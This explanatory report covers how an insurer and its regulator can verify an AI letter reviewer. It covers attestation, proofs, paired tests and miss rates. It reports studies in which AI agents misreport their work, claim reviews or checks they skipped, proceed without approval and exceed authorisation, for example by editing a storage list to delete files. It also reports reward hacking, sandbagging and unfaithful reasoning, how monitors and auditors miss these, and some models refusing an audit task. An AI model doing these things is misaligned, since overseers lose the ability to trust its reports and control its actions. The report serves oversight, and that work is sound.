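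The auditor also needs the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song notes that someone who buys access to a closed model never has all of these. Sending the same letters to a second company that offers the same model is no substitute. *SVIP* (2024) notes that this at least doubles the cost, that two honest companies may return different text, and that two dishonest ones may coordinate their answers.

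### Detecting a substitute from its text

An insurer that rents its model may have only the returned text to check. Cai and colleagues tested several ways to detect a substitute model from text, with poor results. Asking the model who it is revealed at most its family and maker, and an instruction to claim another identity often changed the answer. Classifiers that look for a model's writing style distinguished quantised models from the originals with close to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of many outputs also failed to detect a quantised copy when it wrote only 20% of them.

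A provider can defeat standard test questions by recognising them and sending them to the stated model. The insurer could do the same to its regulator if it knew which letters were tests. Cai and colleagues had more success with log probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible token, but many providers release few of these scores or none.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a newer test, does better with text alone. It uses a trusted copy of the claimed model to measure how unlikely each reply is. An honest provider's settings tend to make all its replies slightly more or less likely, so the test first adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. It then counts the replies that are still far from the expected likelihood. Each audit used 200 requests, less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes of GPU time.

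When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, *API-TAIL* detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits. But it did badly with close relatives of the claimed model. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer. The test never detected it at a 10% share, and detected it in only 7% of audits at a 25% share. The insurer's contractor might well choose such a model, because its verdicts would look familiar.

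*API-TAIL* also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't check a closed model. It tests each batch as a whole, so if a batch were flagged, the insurer would know to question its provider but not which customers' letters to review again.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the regulator must trust | What can stay private | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of a public reviewer (Jin and colleagues) | The cloud platform, and any outside company that hosts the model | The working agent | 25 to 38% slower; 18.5 times the hourly machine cost |
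| Attestation with secret rules (Bicakci) | The hardware maker, the keeper of the manifest and whoever has read the rules | Model and rules | Not measured |
| Attested test of a secret model (Schnabl and colleagues) | The hardware maker and the auditor's choice of test | Weights and test questions | About 48 times the GPU price, on ordinary processors |
| Proof with an open model (Solberg) | The mathematics and the checking software | Little, since the proof is not zero-knowledge | 41 to 50 times the running time |
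| Proof with hidden weights (FlashProve) | The mathematics and the checking software | Weights | 71 to 93 times the time to read the prompt, according to Song |
| Re-running a sample (Karvonen and colleagues) | The auditor's copy of the model and its record of normal variation | Nothing that the auditor needs for the re-run | One extra pass through the model per sampled record |
| Statistical test of text (*API-TAIL*) | The auditor's copy of the model, and that the provider can't recognise test requests | The provider's settings | Under $0.16 in fees for 200 requests |

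The overhead figures come from different models and machines, so they show only the rough scale. Attestation and cryptographic proofs can cover every letter. The other two methods check samples, so they are better at catching a lasting substitution, like the one in July, than a single skipped review.

### What the insurer should choose

The methods available to the insurer depend on which model it uses. With an open model, the insurer can load the weights into a protected GPU, let an auditor re-run verdicts and, if necessary, produce a mathematical proof. With a closed model accessed over the internet, it can attest only to its own calling code unless the provider supplies attestations too.

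For an open model, attesting every verdict is the most practical main safeguard. The measured program should contain the rule set and check the hash of the weights when it loads them. The signed document should include separate hashes for the letter, the policy, the customer's file and the verdict, so a customer can check her letter without the rest of the prompt. The insurer sends only about 60 letters an hour, so its GPU would often handle one at a time, and 15% is a better estimate of the slowdown than 3%.

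The same hardware can protect the key that signs letters for the mail server. In Bicakci's design, the protected program generates its own signing key and the attestation certifies that key. If the insurer does this, nobody at the company ever holds the key, and the mail server can refuse signatures from any program that isn't on the approved list. The regulator should keep the official copy of the list. In July, the contractor's smaller model would have failed the check on the weights, so the program would have signed nothing. The letters would have stayed in the queue until someone restored the old model or the regulator approved the new one.

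Attestation makes the regulator dependent on a hardware maker, so an auditor should also re-run about 200 verdicts a month on a separate machine. Anyone who forged the attestations would still have to produce output that matched the stated model's. Mathematical proofs would remove the dependence for $640 a month. The main obstacle now is that the insurer would have to use the whole-number version of the model for every review, which is hard to justify for ordinary letters about floors and excesses while the tools are so new.

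A closed model may still be the better reviewer. If tests showed that it let through half as many false promises as the best open model, customers would probably be safer with it. The insurer should then tell the regulator that it has only the provider's word for which model reads the letters.

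## Whether the reviewer makes the checks it reports

In May, a broken database link left the reviewer with blank customer files, and it reported checks that it couldn't have made. Attestations would not have exposed this, because the stated reviewer did run on the documents it received.

### What counts as a check

A reviewer checks a letter against a rule if its result for that rule depends on whether the letter follows it. The insurer's reviewer wasn't checking figures in May, because it would have passed any figure.

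Under this definition, a reviewer hasn't checked the excess if a different excess in the customer's file would have led to the same result, even if the log shows that the reviewer opened the file.

Another reviewer might guess from style. Suppose letters with wrong figures tend to be long and disorganised, and the reviewer fails any letter like that. It could be right most of the time, but it would miss a wrong excess in a tidy letter. Such shortcuts can score well in tests. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tried simple models that use only which words a text contains and are not given the rules. On four of seven public test sets for compliance, these models did so well that the sets couldn't show whether a detector was applying the rules. On one set the score was 0.982, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

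A trained classifier may take in the letter and the file together and return an answer without a separate, identifiable step for comparing the figures. It still checks the figures if a wrong one changes its answer.

Some rules do require a particular step. If the insurer required claims handlers to ring the customer before refusing a claim, a correct refusal without the call would still break the rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that earned full marks for its final result but never confirmed that its changes had taken effect. Only a record of the agent's actions could reveal that. The insurer's four rules all concern what the letter contains, so dependence is the right test for them.

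A reviewer's result can depend to varying degrees on what it reports checking. The reviewer might notice an error of £100 but overlook one of £1, or misread a plumber's ambiguous report. To test whether the reviewer makes a check, rather than how accurately it does so, a tester should use breaches that nobody would dispute. If the result doesn't change even then, the reviewer isn't making the check.

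### Models that agree to a procedure and skip it

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether AI models follow instructions about how to do a task. In the main experiment, each model had 50 files to check. It could open them one at a time or process them all with a single batch call. Shin compared what the models wrote with the software's log of what they did.

With the default wording, none of the six models opened any file individually in 60 sessions. In all ten of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files one by one, then used the batch call instead.

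The prompt's wording makes this result harder to interpret. The paper describes the task as reading each file individually, but gives the default wording only as "check these files". If the models saw nothing more, they broke no explicit instruction by reading the files in a batch, although a promise to read them individually was still false. When the prompt told the models not to batch read, four of the six opened at least 90% of the files individually. GPT-4o still opened none that way, and Llama 3.3 opened 10%.

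In another experiment, Shin removed the batch tool for three models. The share of files opened individually rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama reached only 24%.

Compliance also depended on the task. Models followed the procedure 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision as an audit trail, but only 4% of the time when they had to find and mask personal data before analysing a document. The masking task had no batch tool, so the temptation of a quicker tool can't explain the failure.

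Shin's explanation is that training rewards models for text that people like, but the people who rate the text can't see how the model did the work. The paper's first theorem formalises this by assuming that the reward depends only on the text, that the user's benefit depends on the procedure, and that different procedures can produce the same text. Two models can then earn the same reward although only one followed the instructions, so such training doesn't favour the requested procedure. The conclusion that models will take shortcuts also requires the assumption that training favours whatever takes less effort. Shin didn't test the explanation by training models with a different reward.

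The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models did better in 2026 experiments by Smyth and colleagues, which used a more lenient test that counted files read in a batch as read. Even so, the best model, Claude Fable 5, read every file in only 47 of 100 runs. Across all the models, agents falsely reported a complete review in 36% of runs. Claude Opus 5 disclosed that its review was incomplete in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in three of 59.

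*AgentLens* (2026) reports similar problems in coding agents used in production. At least 15 of 32 reviews described agents that skipped or merged steps, or went ahead without waiting for approval. At least ten described verification failures, such as agents claiming that all checks had passed when some had failed.

A batch read can be as good a check as opening files one by one if it returns the full text, because the model gets the same words as it would from 50 separate reads. In Shin's opening example, the batch call summarises all the files at once, so the model may never see the sentence that matters. The insurer's reviewer always reads in a batch, because its software puts the letter, the policy and the customer's file into one prompt, and the model needs them together to compare them. However, research cited by Shin found that models can neglect the middle of a long input. The insurer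 should therefore confirm that the whole file arrived and test whether a wrong figure changes the result wherever it appears in the prompt.

### Whether a reader could tell from the text

Shin also gave nine non-expert raters the text from 29 items, without the logs, and asked them to tell genuine compliance from partial and false compliance. The model had genuinely complied in 15 cases, but by majority vote the raters recognised none of them.

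Shin's second theorem concludes that no reader, human or AI, can reliably recover from text alone whether a model did what it claimed. The argument has four steps:

1. A reader who sees only the text Y can base a judgement only on Y. Call the judgement f(Y).
2. Processing a text can't add information that the text lacks. If B is the model's behaviour, then I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y), where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.
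3. The behaviour has a part that the text predicts, E[B | Y], and a remainder, D = B − E[B | Y].
4. The remainder is statistically independent of the text. It follows that I(D; f(Y)) = 0, so no reader of the text can learn anything about the remainder.

The first two steps hold for any text, the third is a definition, and the fourth is an assumption that the conclusion depends on.

A small example shows how strong this assumption is. Let B be 1 if an agent opened the files individually and 0 if it didn't. Suppose that 50% of the agents that write only "all files checked" opened the files individually, compared with 90% of those that quote a line from each file. The remainder is then either 0.5 or −0.5 after the short text, and either 0.1 or −0.9 after the quotations. Its possible values depend on the text, so the two aren't independent.

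For a yes-or-no behaviour like this, the assumption holds in only two situations. One is when every text settles whether the behaviour occurred, and Shin acknowledges that a reader can then recover everything. The other is when every text leaves the same odds that the behaviour occurred, and then the theorem shows only that nobody can learn about the behaviour from a text that carries no information about it. Experiments are needed to find out whether real reports are that uninformative.

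Shin's own experiment doesn't settle whether the text carried enough information to classify the cases. AI judges that saw the same 29 items were right 40 to 53% of the time on average, and the best was right 60% of the time. Random guessing among three categories would score about 33%, which suggests that the text carried some information. But 15 of the 29 cases were compliant, so a judge that always answered "compliant" would have scored 52%. The human raters recognised fewer of those 15 than the five or so expected from random guessing, probably because they were too suspicious rather than because they lacked information.

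Planted faults, like those in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, give better evidence that what a reviewer writes can show what it did. A report that correctly describes a fault on line 20 is good evidence that line 20 reached the agent, whereas any program can write "figures: pass". The insurer can therefore learn more from the reviewer's text by requiring details that are hard to supply without the documents.

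### Whether stated reasons match what drove the answer

The insurer could also ask the reviewer to explain each result. Many models already write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) calls a judge's explanation faithful if it reflects the evidence that determined the decision, which even a convincing explanation may not do.

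*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted an answer into the question. One model was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it worked backwards from 4 to get an intermediate value of 0.8. In such tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

AI judges, whose work is closer to the reviewer's, behave similarly. *The Silent Judge* (2025) asked models to choose between two labelled responses, then swapped the labels. The judges consistently favoured a response labelled as dating from 2025 over one labelled 1950, and their explanations never mentioned the label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found similar hidden influences across several datasets, although judges occasionally acknowledged the label on factual questions. At the insurer,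 a note that a senior claims handler had approved the wording might help a letter pass, even if the reviewer's explanation mentioned only the policy.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A model may also mention a hint only to reject it, so a mention doesn't prove influence. Researchers often use another AI model to decide whether the reasoning includes an acknowledgement of the hint's influence, and one such model agreed with human readers only 80% of the time. The acknowledgement rates are therefore rough measures of faithfulness, but they still give the insurer no reason to treat an explanation as proof.

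*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a correct, consistent chain of steps may be an explanation composed after the fact, so checking for consistency isn't enough. A stronger test is to change a step and see whether the result changes. For example, a tester could edit the reviewer's reasoning to give the excess in the file as £250 instead of £350, then let the model continue. If the result stays the same, the model probably didn't use that step. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors in this way and finds that the role of written reasoning varies with task difficulty. The insurer therefore shouldn't assume that a result from hard claims also holds for easy ones.

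**Citing a rule without applying it.** Some guard models cite the right rule but would give the same verdict without it. Sadhu and colleagues call this rule blindness. In their example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company kept it for 400. A guard correctly reported a violation, but it still reported one when the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one.

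Some guards, such as Llama Guard 3, can't follow the customer's rules because they never receive them. Latent Policy Guard receives the rules and cited the position of the relevant clause correctly 91 to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that allowed the conduct.

*LPG* (2026), the paper on this guard's design, had found a similar weakness in other models. For cases that broke a rule, it removed only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built specifically for this kind of review, did so in only 36%.

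Sadhu and colleagues found that a guard lost no accuracy when it had no rules at all, while *LPG* reports a drop of 12 to 20 percentage points. The two papers used different models and test cases, but both found that the particular clause mattered less than it should and that step-by-step reasoning helped. The insurer should therefore let its reviewer reason before it gives a result, even if the written reasoning is an unreliable account of how the model reached that result. A fast first stage that answers without reasoning is more likely to react to the general look of a letter.

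### Traces and quotations

A trace is the software's record of what the reviewer did, including the files it opened, the tools it used and the order of events. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *CXBench* how to compare a trace with written rules. They built 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including insurance, and tested seven models with a simulated customer. For each rule, a card lists the regulation, the situations where it applies and the evidence the trace should contain.

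In one example, two agents file the same dispute for a bank customer, but only one tells her she must confirm it in writing. The final records are identical, so the omission is visible only in the trace. Across 840 runs, 69% reached the right outcome, but 14% also passed the checks on procedure.

*CXBench* used fixed code to check things like the order of events, and an AI judge to assess the meaning of what the agents wrote. Of the 466 runs with a correct outcome and a faulty procedure, the judge alone caught 329, the code alone caught 38, and both caught the other 99. So a trace often needs a further AI system to interpret it, and that system can be wrong, as the METR and Redwood investigators found with their analysis agents. The *CXBench* judge agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 traces, but when it passed a procedure, the expert agreed only 70% of the time. The researchers had also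 used these traces to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

For the insurer's rule on figures, a card could require evidence that the customer's current file was in the prompt before the reviewer gave its result. Like the decision record, this evidence wouldn't establish that the model used the file. If ordinary code compares the excess in the letter with the excess in the file, the trace can record both numbers and the outcome, and anyone who reads the code can confirm that a mismatch leads to a fail.

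A reviewer can quote a passage for each rule it checks. The insurer's design already has the reviewer quote the passages behind its results. Genuine quotations are evidence that those passages reached the model. They also let a claims handler compare two short passages instead of searching a long policy, which saves time. Some guards don't provide a quotation for each rule. The guard in *AdaGuard* (2026), for example, writes one overall analysis and lists the broken rules, but doesn't explain each rule separately.

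A correct quotation doesn't prove that the model applied it, just as Latent Policy Guard could cite a clause and give the same verdict without that clause. The insurer should at least ask for the quotation before the result. A language model generates each token using only the text before it, so a quotation that comes after the result can't have influenced the result.

Quotations also work badly for a rule that forbids something. If a letter contains no personal data about a third party, the reviewer has no passage to quote. It could list every person the letter mentions and explain why each belongs there, but it might leave someone out.

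### A paired test for the insurer

A paired test changes one fact and checks whether the reviewer's result changes as it should. This directly tests whether the result depends on that fact, and it works even if nobody can see inside the model.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the reviewer checks the excess in the kitchen-floor letter against the file. The correct letter subtracts an excess of £350 from the estimate of £2,400 and offers £2,050. The tester makes a second version with an excess of £250 and an offer of £2,150. The offer has to change too, because otherwise the reviewer could notice the wrong subtraction without looking at the file.

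One pair isn't enough, because most of the insurer's customers might have an excess of £350, and a reviewer that never used the file might then reject £250 because it was unusual. The tester therefore also changes the file, and the policy too if it states the excess, which gives four combinations. The last two columns show how two faulty reviewers would respond.

| Version | Excess and offer in the letter | Excess in the file | Correct result for figures | Reviewer that passes everything | Reviewer that judges the letter alone |
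|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £350, £2,050 | £350 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | £250, £2,150 | £350 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| C | £250, £2,150 | £250 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D | £350, £2,050 | £250 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The reviewer that judges only the letter gets A and B right, so a single pair would not have revealed its fault. It gets C and D wrong because it can't respond to the change in the file. Sadhu and colleagues use the same principle in a test set that pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone determines the answer.

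The results for the other three rules should stay the same in all four versions. If "personal data" also changes to "fail" in version B, the reviewer may be reacting to a general impression that something is wrong with the letter.

A language model can give different results on the same letter, so a change in result may be due to chance. A reviewer that failed one letter in ten at random would pass A and fail B 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), but it would get all four versions right less than 1% of the time. Running each version ten times would make an accidental success very unlikely.

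The tester also needs to make changes that should not affect the verdict, such as writing £350.00 in place of £350. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case where a Claude Haiku model judged an agent's conduct unsafe under a rule that used "must not", but safe when the researchers changed the wording to "is prohibited from". A reviewer that sensitive could seem to respond to a wrong excess when it would have responded to any change in the text. Some changes are harder to interpret, because a slightly stricter rule can properly change the verdict on a borderline letter, which is another reason to start with a clear error such as the wrong excess.

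**Other rules.** To test the rule on cover, the tester could change the policy but keep the same letter, which promises to replace a floor rotted by a slow leak. The letter should fail if the policy excludes slow leaks and pass if it covers them. This matters because a general model may apply terms common in its training data instead of those in the insurer's policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image reviewers with the same picture under two opposed policies. Several identified the risky content but gave the same decision under both.

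If the insurer's reviewer fails this test, rewording its prompt may not fix it. *SingGuard* (2026) makes the same point about guards in general and describes training a guard on edited rules. The edits add exceptions or narrow a rule, and the training data gives the correct answer under the edited rule, so the model has to read the current rule to answer correctly.

Paired tests can also check the reviewer's explanations. *Position* (2026) describes a method that changes the factor the model called decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour then matches what its explanation implied. Suppose the reviewer says it failed a letter because the plumber's report describes a leak that lasted for months. The tester changes the report to describe a pipe that burst that morning, which the policy covers. If the reviewer still fails the letter, its explanation was incomplete.

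A paired test can show that a reviewer's verdict depends on the facts, but only for the facts and letters used in the test, and only at the time of the test. A reviewer that catches a wrong excess may still overlook a wrong date. The insurer's reviewer could have judged all four versions correctly in April, then stopped checking figures when the database link broke in May.

The insurer should therefore run the four versions every morning with fictional customers stored in the live database. A test that supplied its own copy of the file would have bypassed the broken link. With blank files, the reviewer would have passed versions B and D, and staff would have noticed the fault at the next morning's test. The daily letter about the dripping tap might not have revealed it, because the reviewer could still have rejected that promise by reading only the policy.

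## How often the reviewer's verdicts are right

A reviewer can read the right documents, compare them with the letter and still reach the wrong verdict, as the insurer's reviewer did when it took a slow leak for a sudden one. If a bad letter is one that breaks a rule and a good letter is one that breaks none, two rates describe how often this happens:

- Miss rate = bad letters released ÷ all bad letters
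- False alarm rate = good letters stopped ÷ all good letters

An operator can eliminate misses by having the reviewer stop every letter, or eliminate false alarms by having it release every letter, but either policy raises the other error rate.

The log contains verdicts but not the correct answers, so nobody can calculate either rate from the log alone. Staff still find false alarms in their ordinary work. For example, when the gate holds a letter and a claims handler finds nothing wrong with it, the log shows a block followed by a human approval. If the letter goes back to the working agent instead, staff can still look for false alarms, because the rejected drafts are few enough to read.

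Misses don't come to light this way. A bad letter that the reviewer misses is recorded as "release", like thousands of good letters, so nobody has a reason to look at it again. A customer who was wrongly promised a new floor won't complain until the insurer refuses to pay.

To find misses, someone has to read released letters and judge them again. Suppose the reviewer released 9,877 letters in a month and 17 of them were bad. Staff would have to read a random sample of about 1,600 letters to have a 95% chance of finding even one bad letter, which would take 80 hours at three minutes per letter. Developers therefore usually measure misses on a set of cases they already know to be bad.

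### Anthropic's figures for auto mode

Anthropic measured the false alarm rate and the miss rate of the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. The false alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff. Anthropic used two other sets of actions to measure misses.

The reviewer missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, for example by putting a password in a web address.

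Most of these misses come from the reviewer's second stage, which can overturn the first stage's blocks. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real overeager actions and 1.8% of the synthetic ones. Adding the second stage more than doubled the miss rate on the real ones and roughly tripled it on the synthetic ones.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone discovered the problem afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a reviewer to catch too.

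Anthropic considers 17% a large improvement on running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse than having a person carefully approve each action. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study of how careful people are in practice, in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt.

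The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), a miss rate of 11%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers stopped six and missed the other 110, so adding a human approver to auto mode would have caught only six more.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, although they knew someone was evaluating them. They also tired of the prompts, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A claims handler who sees a few held letters a day may well do better.

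The study gives no false alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

The same article reports two tests by outside firms. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real work.

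Trajectory Labs tested whether hostile text could hijack the agent, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is very weak evidence about the reviewer, because such attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with auto mode off and no other safeguards. The agents resisted nearly all of them on their own, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch.

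### An independent test on ambiguous tasks

Researchers outside Anthropic got a much less favourable result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in auto mode. Each task was to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The user's aim was clear, but many requests were vague about exactly what the agent was allowed to act on.

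A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds other people's jobs with similar names. A fixed rule determined which items each request authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system the user had named. An action was unsafe if it affected anything else. A Claude Opus model compared each action with the list of authorised items, and a person who rechecked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

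The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones and blocked about 20% of the safe ones.

| Actions | Unsafe | Unsafe but allowed | Safe | Safe but blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the reviewer | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits inside the project | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

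Auto mode allows file edits inside the user's project without review, so all 51 unsafe edits went through. Most were in the tasks about stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a file from storage, it edited the list of stored files instead. This is a gap in what gets reviewed, and the insurer's equivalent would be a letter that never reached the reviewer.

The edits counted as deletions because that list stood in for the storage system in the test. In many real projects, editing such a list might delete nothing, but Ji and colleagues point out that some projects keep the files that control live systems in the same folder as the code.

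Without the edits, the miss rate is still 70%. The reviewer's design probably explains much of this, since it doesn't receive command results and so often can't see who owns a job. Auto mode missed 94% of unsafe actions when the request named a single item and 78% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer reacts to the size of an operation instead of checking whether the user authorised each item, though they caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the pattern.

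The reviewer was stricter where mistakes would be more serious, such as on live systems. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75% in those cases, but its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

The researchers ran each task once, with one model, in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, including whether a code repository is public, so repeating the test might produce different rates.

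### Why the results differ

Ji and colleagues say their rates aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, and both sets of figures can be correct. Some of the difference comes from what each test counts. The 81% includes actions the reviewer never saw, so the 70% is the fairer measure of its judgement.

The tests also define a bad action differently. In the August study, anyone who read the commands was meant to see that they were dangerous. In the test by Ji and colleagues, a routine-looking command was unsafe if it cancelled one job belonging to somebody else. A reviewer can recognise such a command as unsafe only if it knows who owns the job.

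Finally, Anthropic collected its 52 actions from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised items next to each other to test the reviewer at the boundary. Their test is therefore good for finding a weakness, but it gives a poor estimate of how often that weakness matters in a normal week.

The same reviewer can have different miss rates on different test sets. Suppose the insurer's reviewer misses 1% of letters with a wrong figure and 40% of letters that promise cover for an unclear kind of leak. On a test set with 90 letters of the first kind and 10 of the second, it would miss about 5 of the 100 letters. If the numbers were reversed, it would miss about 36.

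An insurer that wanted an impressive result could therefore fill its test with letters that contain wrong figures. The regulator should ask for a separate miss rate for each rule, and another for letters where the claim notes or the policy is unclear. It should also ask who chose the test letters and how.

### AI auditors on METR's transcripts

Other tests measure how well AI models find misconduct in the records that agents leave behind. METR (2025) published a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, and people had checked and labelled 2,690 of them. The main labels cover two kinds of behaviour:

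- Reward hacking is getting a good score by cheating. One agent had to build a system for solving programming problems, and it changed the grading code so that every answer passed.
- Sandbagging is deliberately performing worse than one can, for example to hide a dangerous skill.

In METR's tests, an AI auditor reads each transcript and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The tester picks the score at which a transcript is flagged. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but flags more harmless transcripts. METR set the threshold so that 5% of harmless transcripts were flagged, because it estimated its staff could check about that many by hand. The best auditors in 2025 caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

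*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test in October 2026 and added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to do the task with METR's original prompt, so they have no score.

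The figure for sandbagging has barely changed in a year. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, but sandbagging is deliberate failure, which can look like ordinary failure. When METR hid the agents' private reasoning from the auditors, the auditors found about as much reward hacking as before but noticeably less sandbagging. A false promise in a letter is more like reward hacking, because anyone with the letter, the policy and the claim notes has the evidence.

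Auditors can still overlook visible evidence. In one of METR's transcripts, an agent had to make a program run faster. It replaced the clock that timed the program with one that ran a thousand times slower, and described this in a code comment as a "performance trick". The auditor, OpenAI's o4-mini model, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers.

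There is also reason to be cautious about the 80% figure for sandbagging. METR found no sandbagging in existing transcripts, so it created examples by telling a Claude model to sabotage tasks and then editing the instructions out of the model's recorded reasoning. Many of these examples are obvious.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models, partly by examining all five models' internal workings, but couldn't reliably tell them from the harmless ones.

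Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but don't look feasible where catching nearly every case is vital. Catching more cases also produces more false alarms for people to sort through.

### What the rates mean for the insurer's letters

Nobody has measured the insurer's reviewer, so this example uses Anthropic's rates of 17% and 0.4%. Those rates come from coding actions and only illustrate the arithmetic.

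Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 letters are bad. The reviewer holds 83 of them and releases 17. It also holds about 40 of the 9,900 good letters, or 0.4%. Staff therefore find about 123 letters on hold, and about two in three are bad.

If the working agent improves and only ten letters are bad, the reviewer catches about eight. It still holds about 40 good letters, because the number of good letters has hardly changed, so only about one held letter in six is now bad.

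| Bad letters | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Bad letters caught | Bad letters sent | Good letters held | Share of held letters that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 0.4% | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 17% | 0.4% | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 10 | 17% | 5% | 8 | 2 | 500 | 1.6% |

In this example, the reviewer hasn't changed and customers receive fewer bad letters than before. But a regulator who learned that five in six of the reviewer's blocks were mistaken might think the reviewer was getting worse.

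The last row uses the 5% false alarm rate from the transcript tests. At that rate, reading the held letters would take about 25 hours a month, compared with two and a half hours at 0.4%. An insurer might accept the extra work if a stricter setting also caught more bad letters. With ten bad letters a month, the stricter setting could catch at most the two that now get through. The extra hours would be much easier to justify if there were 100 bad letters a month, because it could then catch up to 17 more.

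False alarms take up reading time and can also lead to errors. A handler who finds that most held letters are fine may start approving them without reading closely, as the testers in Anthropic's study did with their prompts. If a correct letter goes back to the working agent for redrafting, the agent may replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

The overall share of correct verdicts would hide all this. If ten of 10,000 letters were bad, a useless program that released every letter would be right 99.9% of the time. The reviewer in the second row would score lower, at 99.6%, because its 40 false alarms outnumber the eight bad letters it catches. The regulator therefore needs both rates and an estimate of how many letters are bad.

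If the insurer knows both rates, it can estimate that number from the share of letters on hold:

Share of bad letters = (share held − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

In the first row, 1.23% of letters are on hold, so the estimate is (0.0123 − 0.004) ÷ (1 − 0.17 − 0.004), or 1%, which is correct. When bad letters are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate can greatly change the estimate. In the second row, if the insurer believed its false alarm rate was 0.3% when it was 0.4%, it would estimate 22 bad letters instead of ten.

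### Planted violations

The insurer can measure its own miss rate by planting many more bad letters like the daily one about the dripping tap. Staff write 300 letters that each break a rule, address them to the same test mailbox and mix them into the normal queue. The reviewer should stop all of them, so each one that reaches the mailbox is a miss.

Suppose the reviewer stops all 300. It could have been lucky, so its true miss rate on such letters could still be above zero. If that rate were 1%, the reviewer would have a 0.99 chance of catching each letter and a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 4.9%, of catching all 300. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate on this kind of letter is below about 1%.

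If the reviewer catches every planted letter, dividing three by the number of planted letters gives an approximate upper limit on its miss rate. With 60 letters, the insurer could claim a miss rate below about 5%. To claim less than 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. If the reviewer missed one of the 300, the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.6%.

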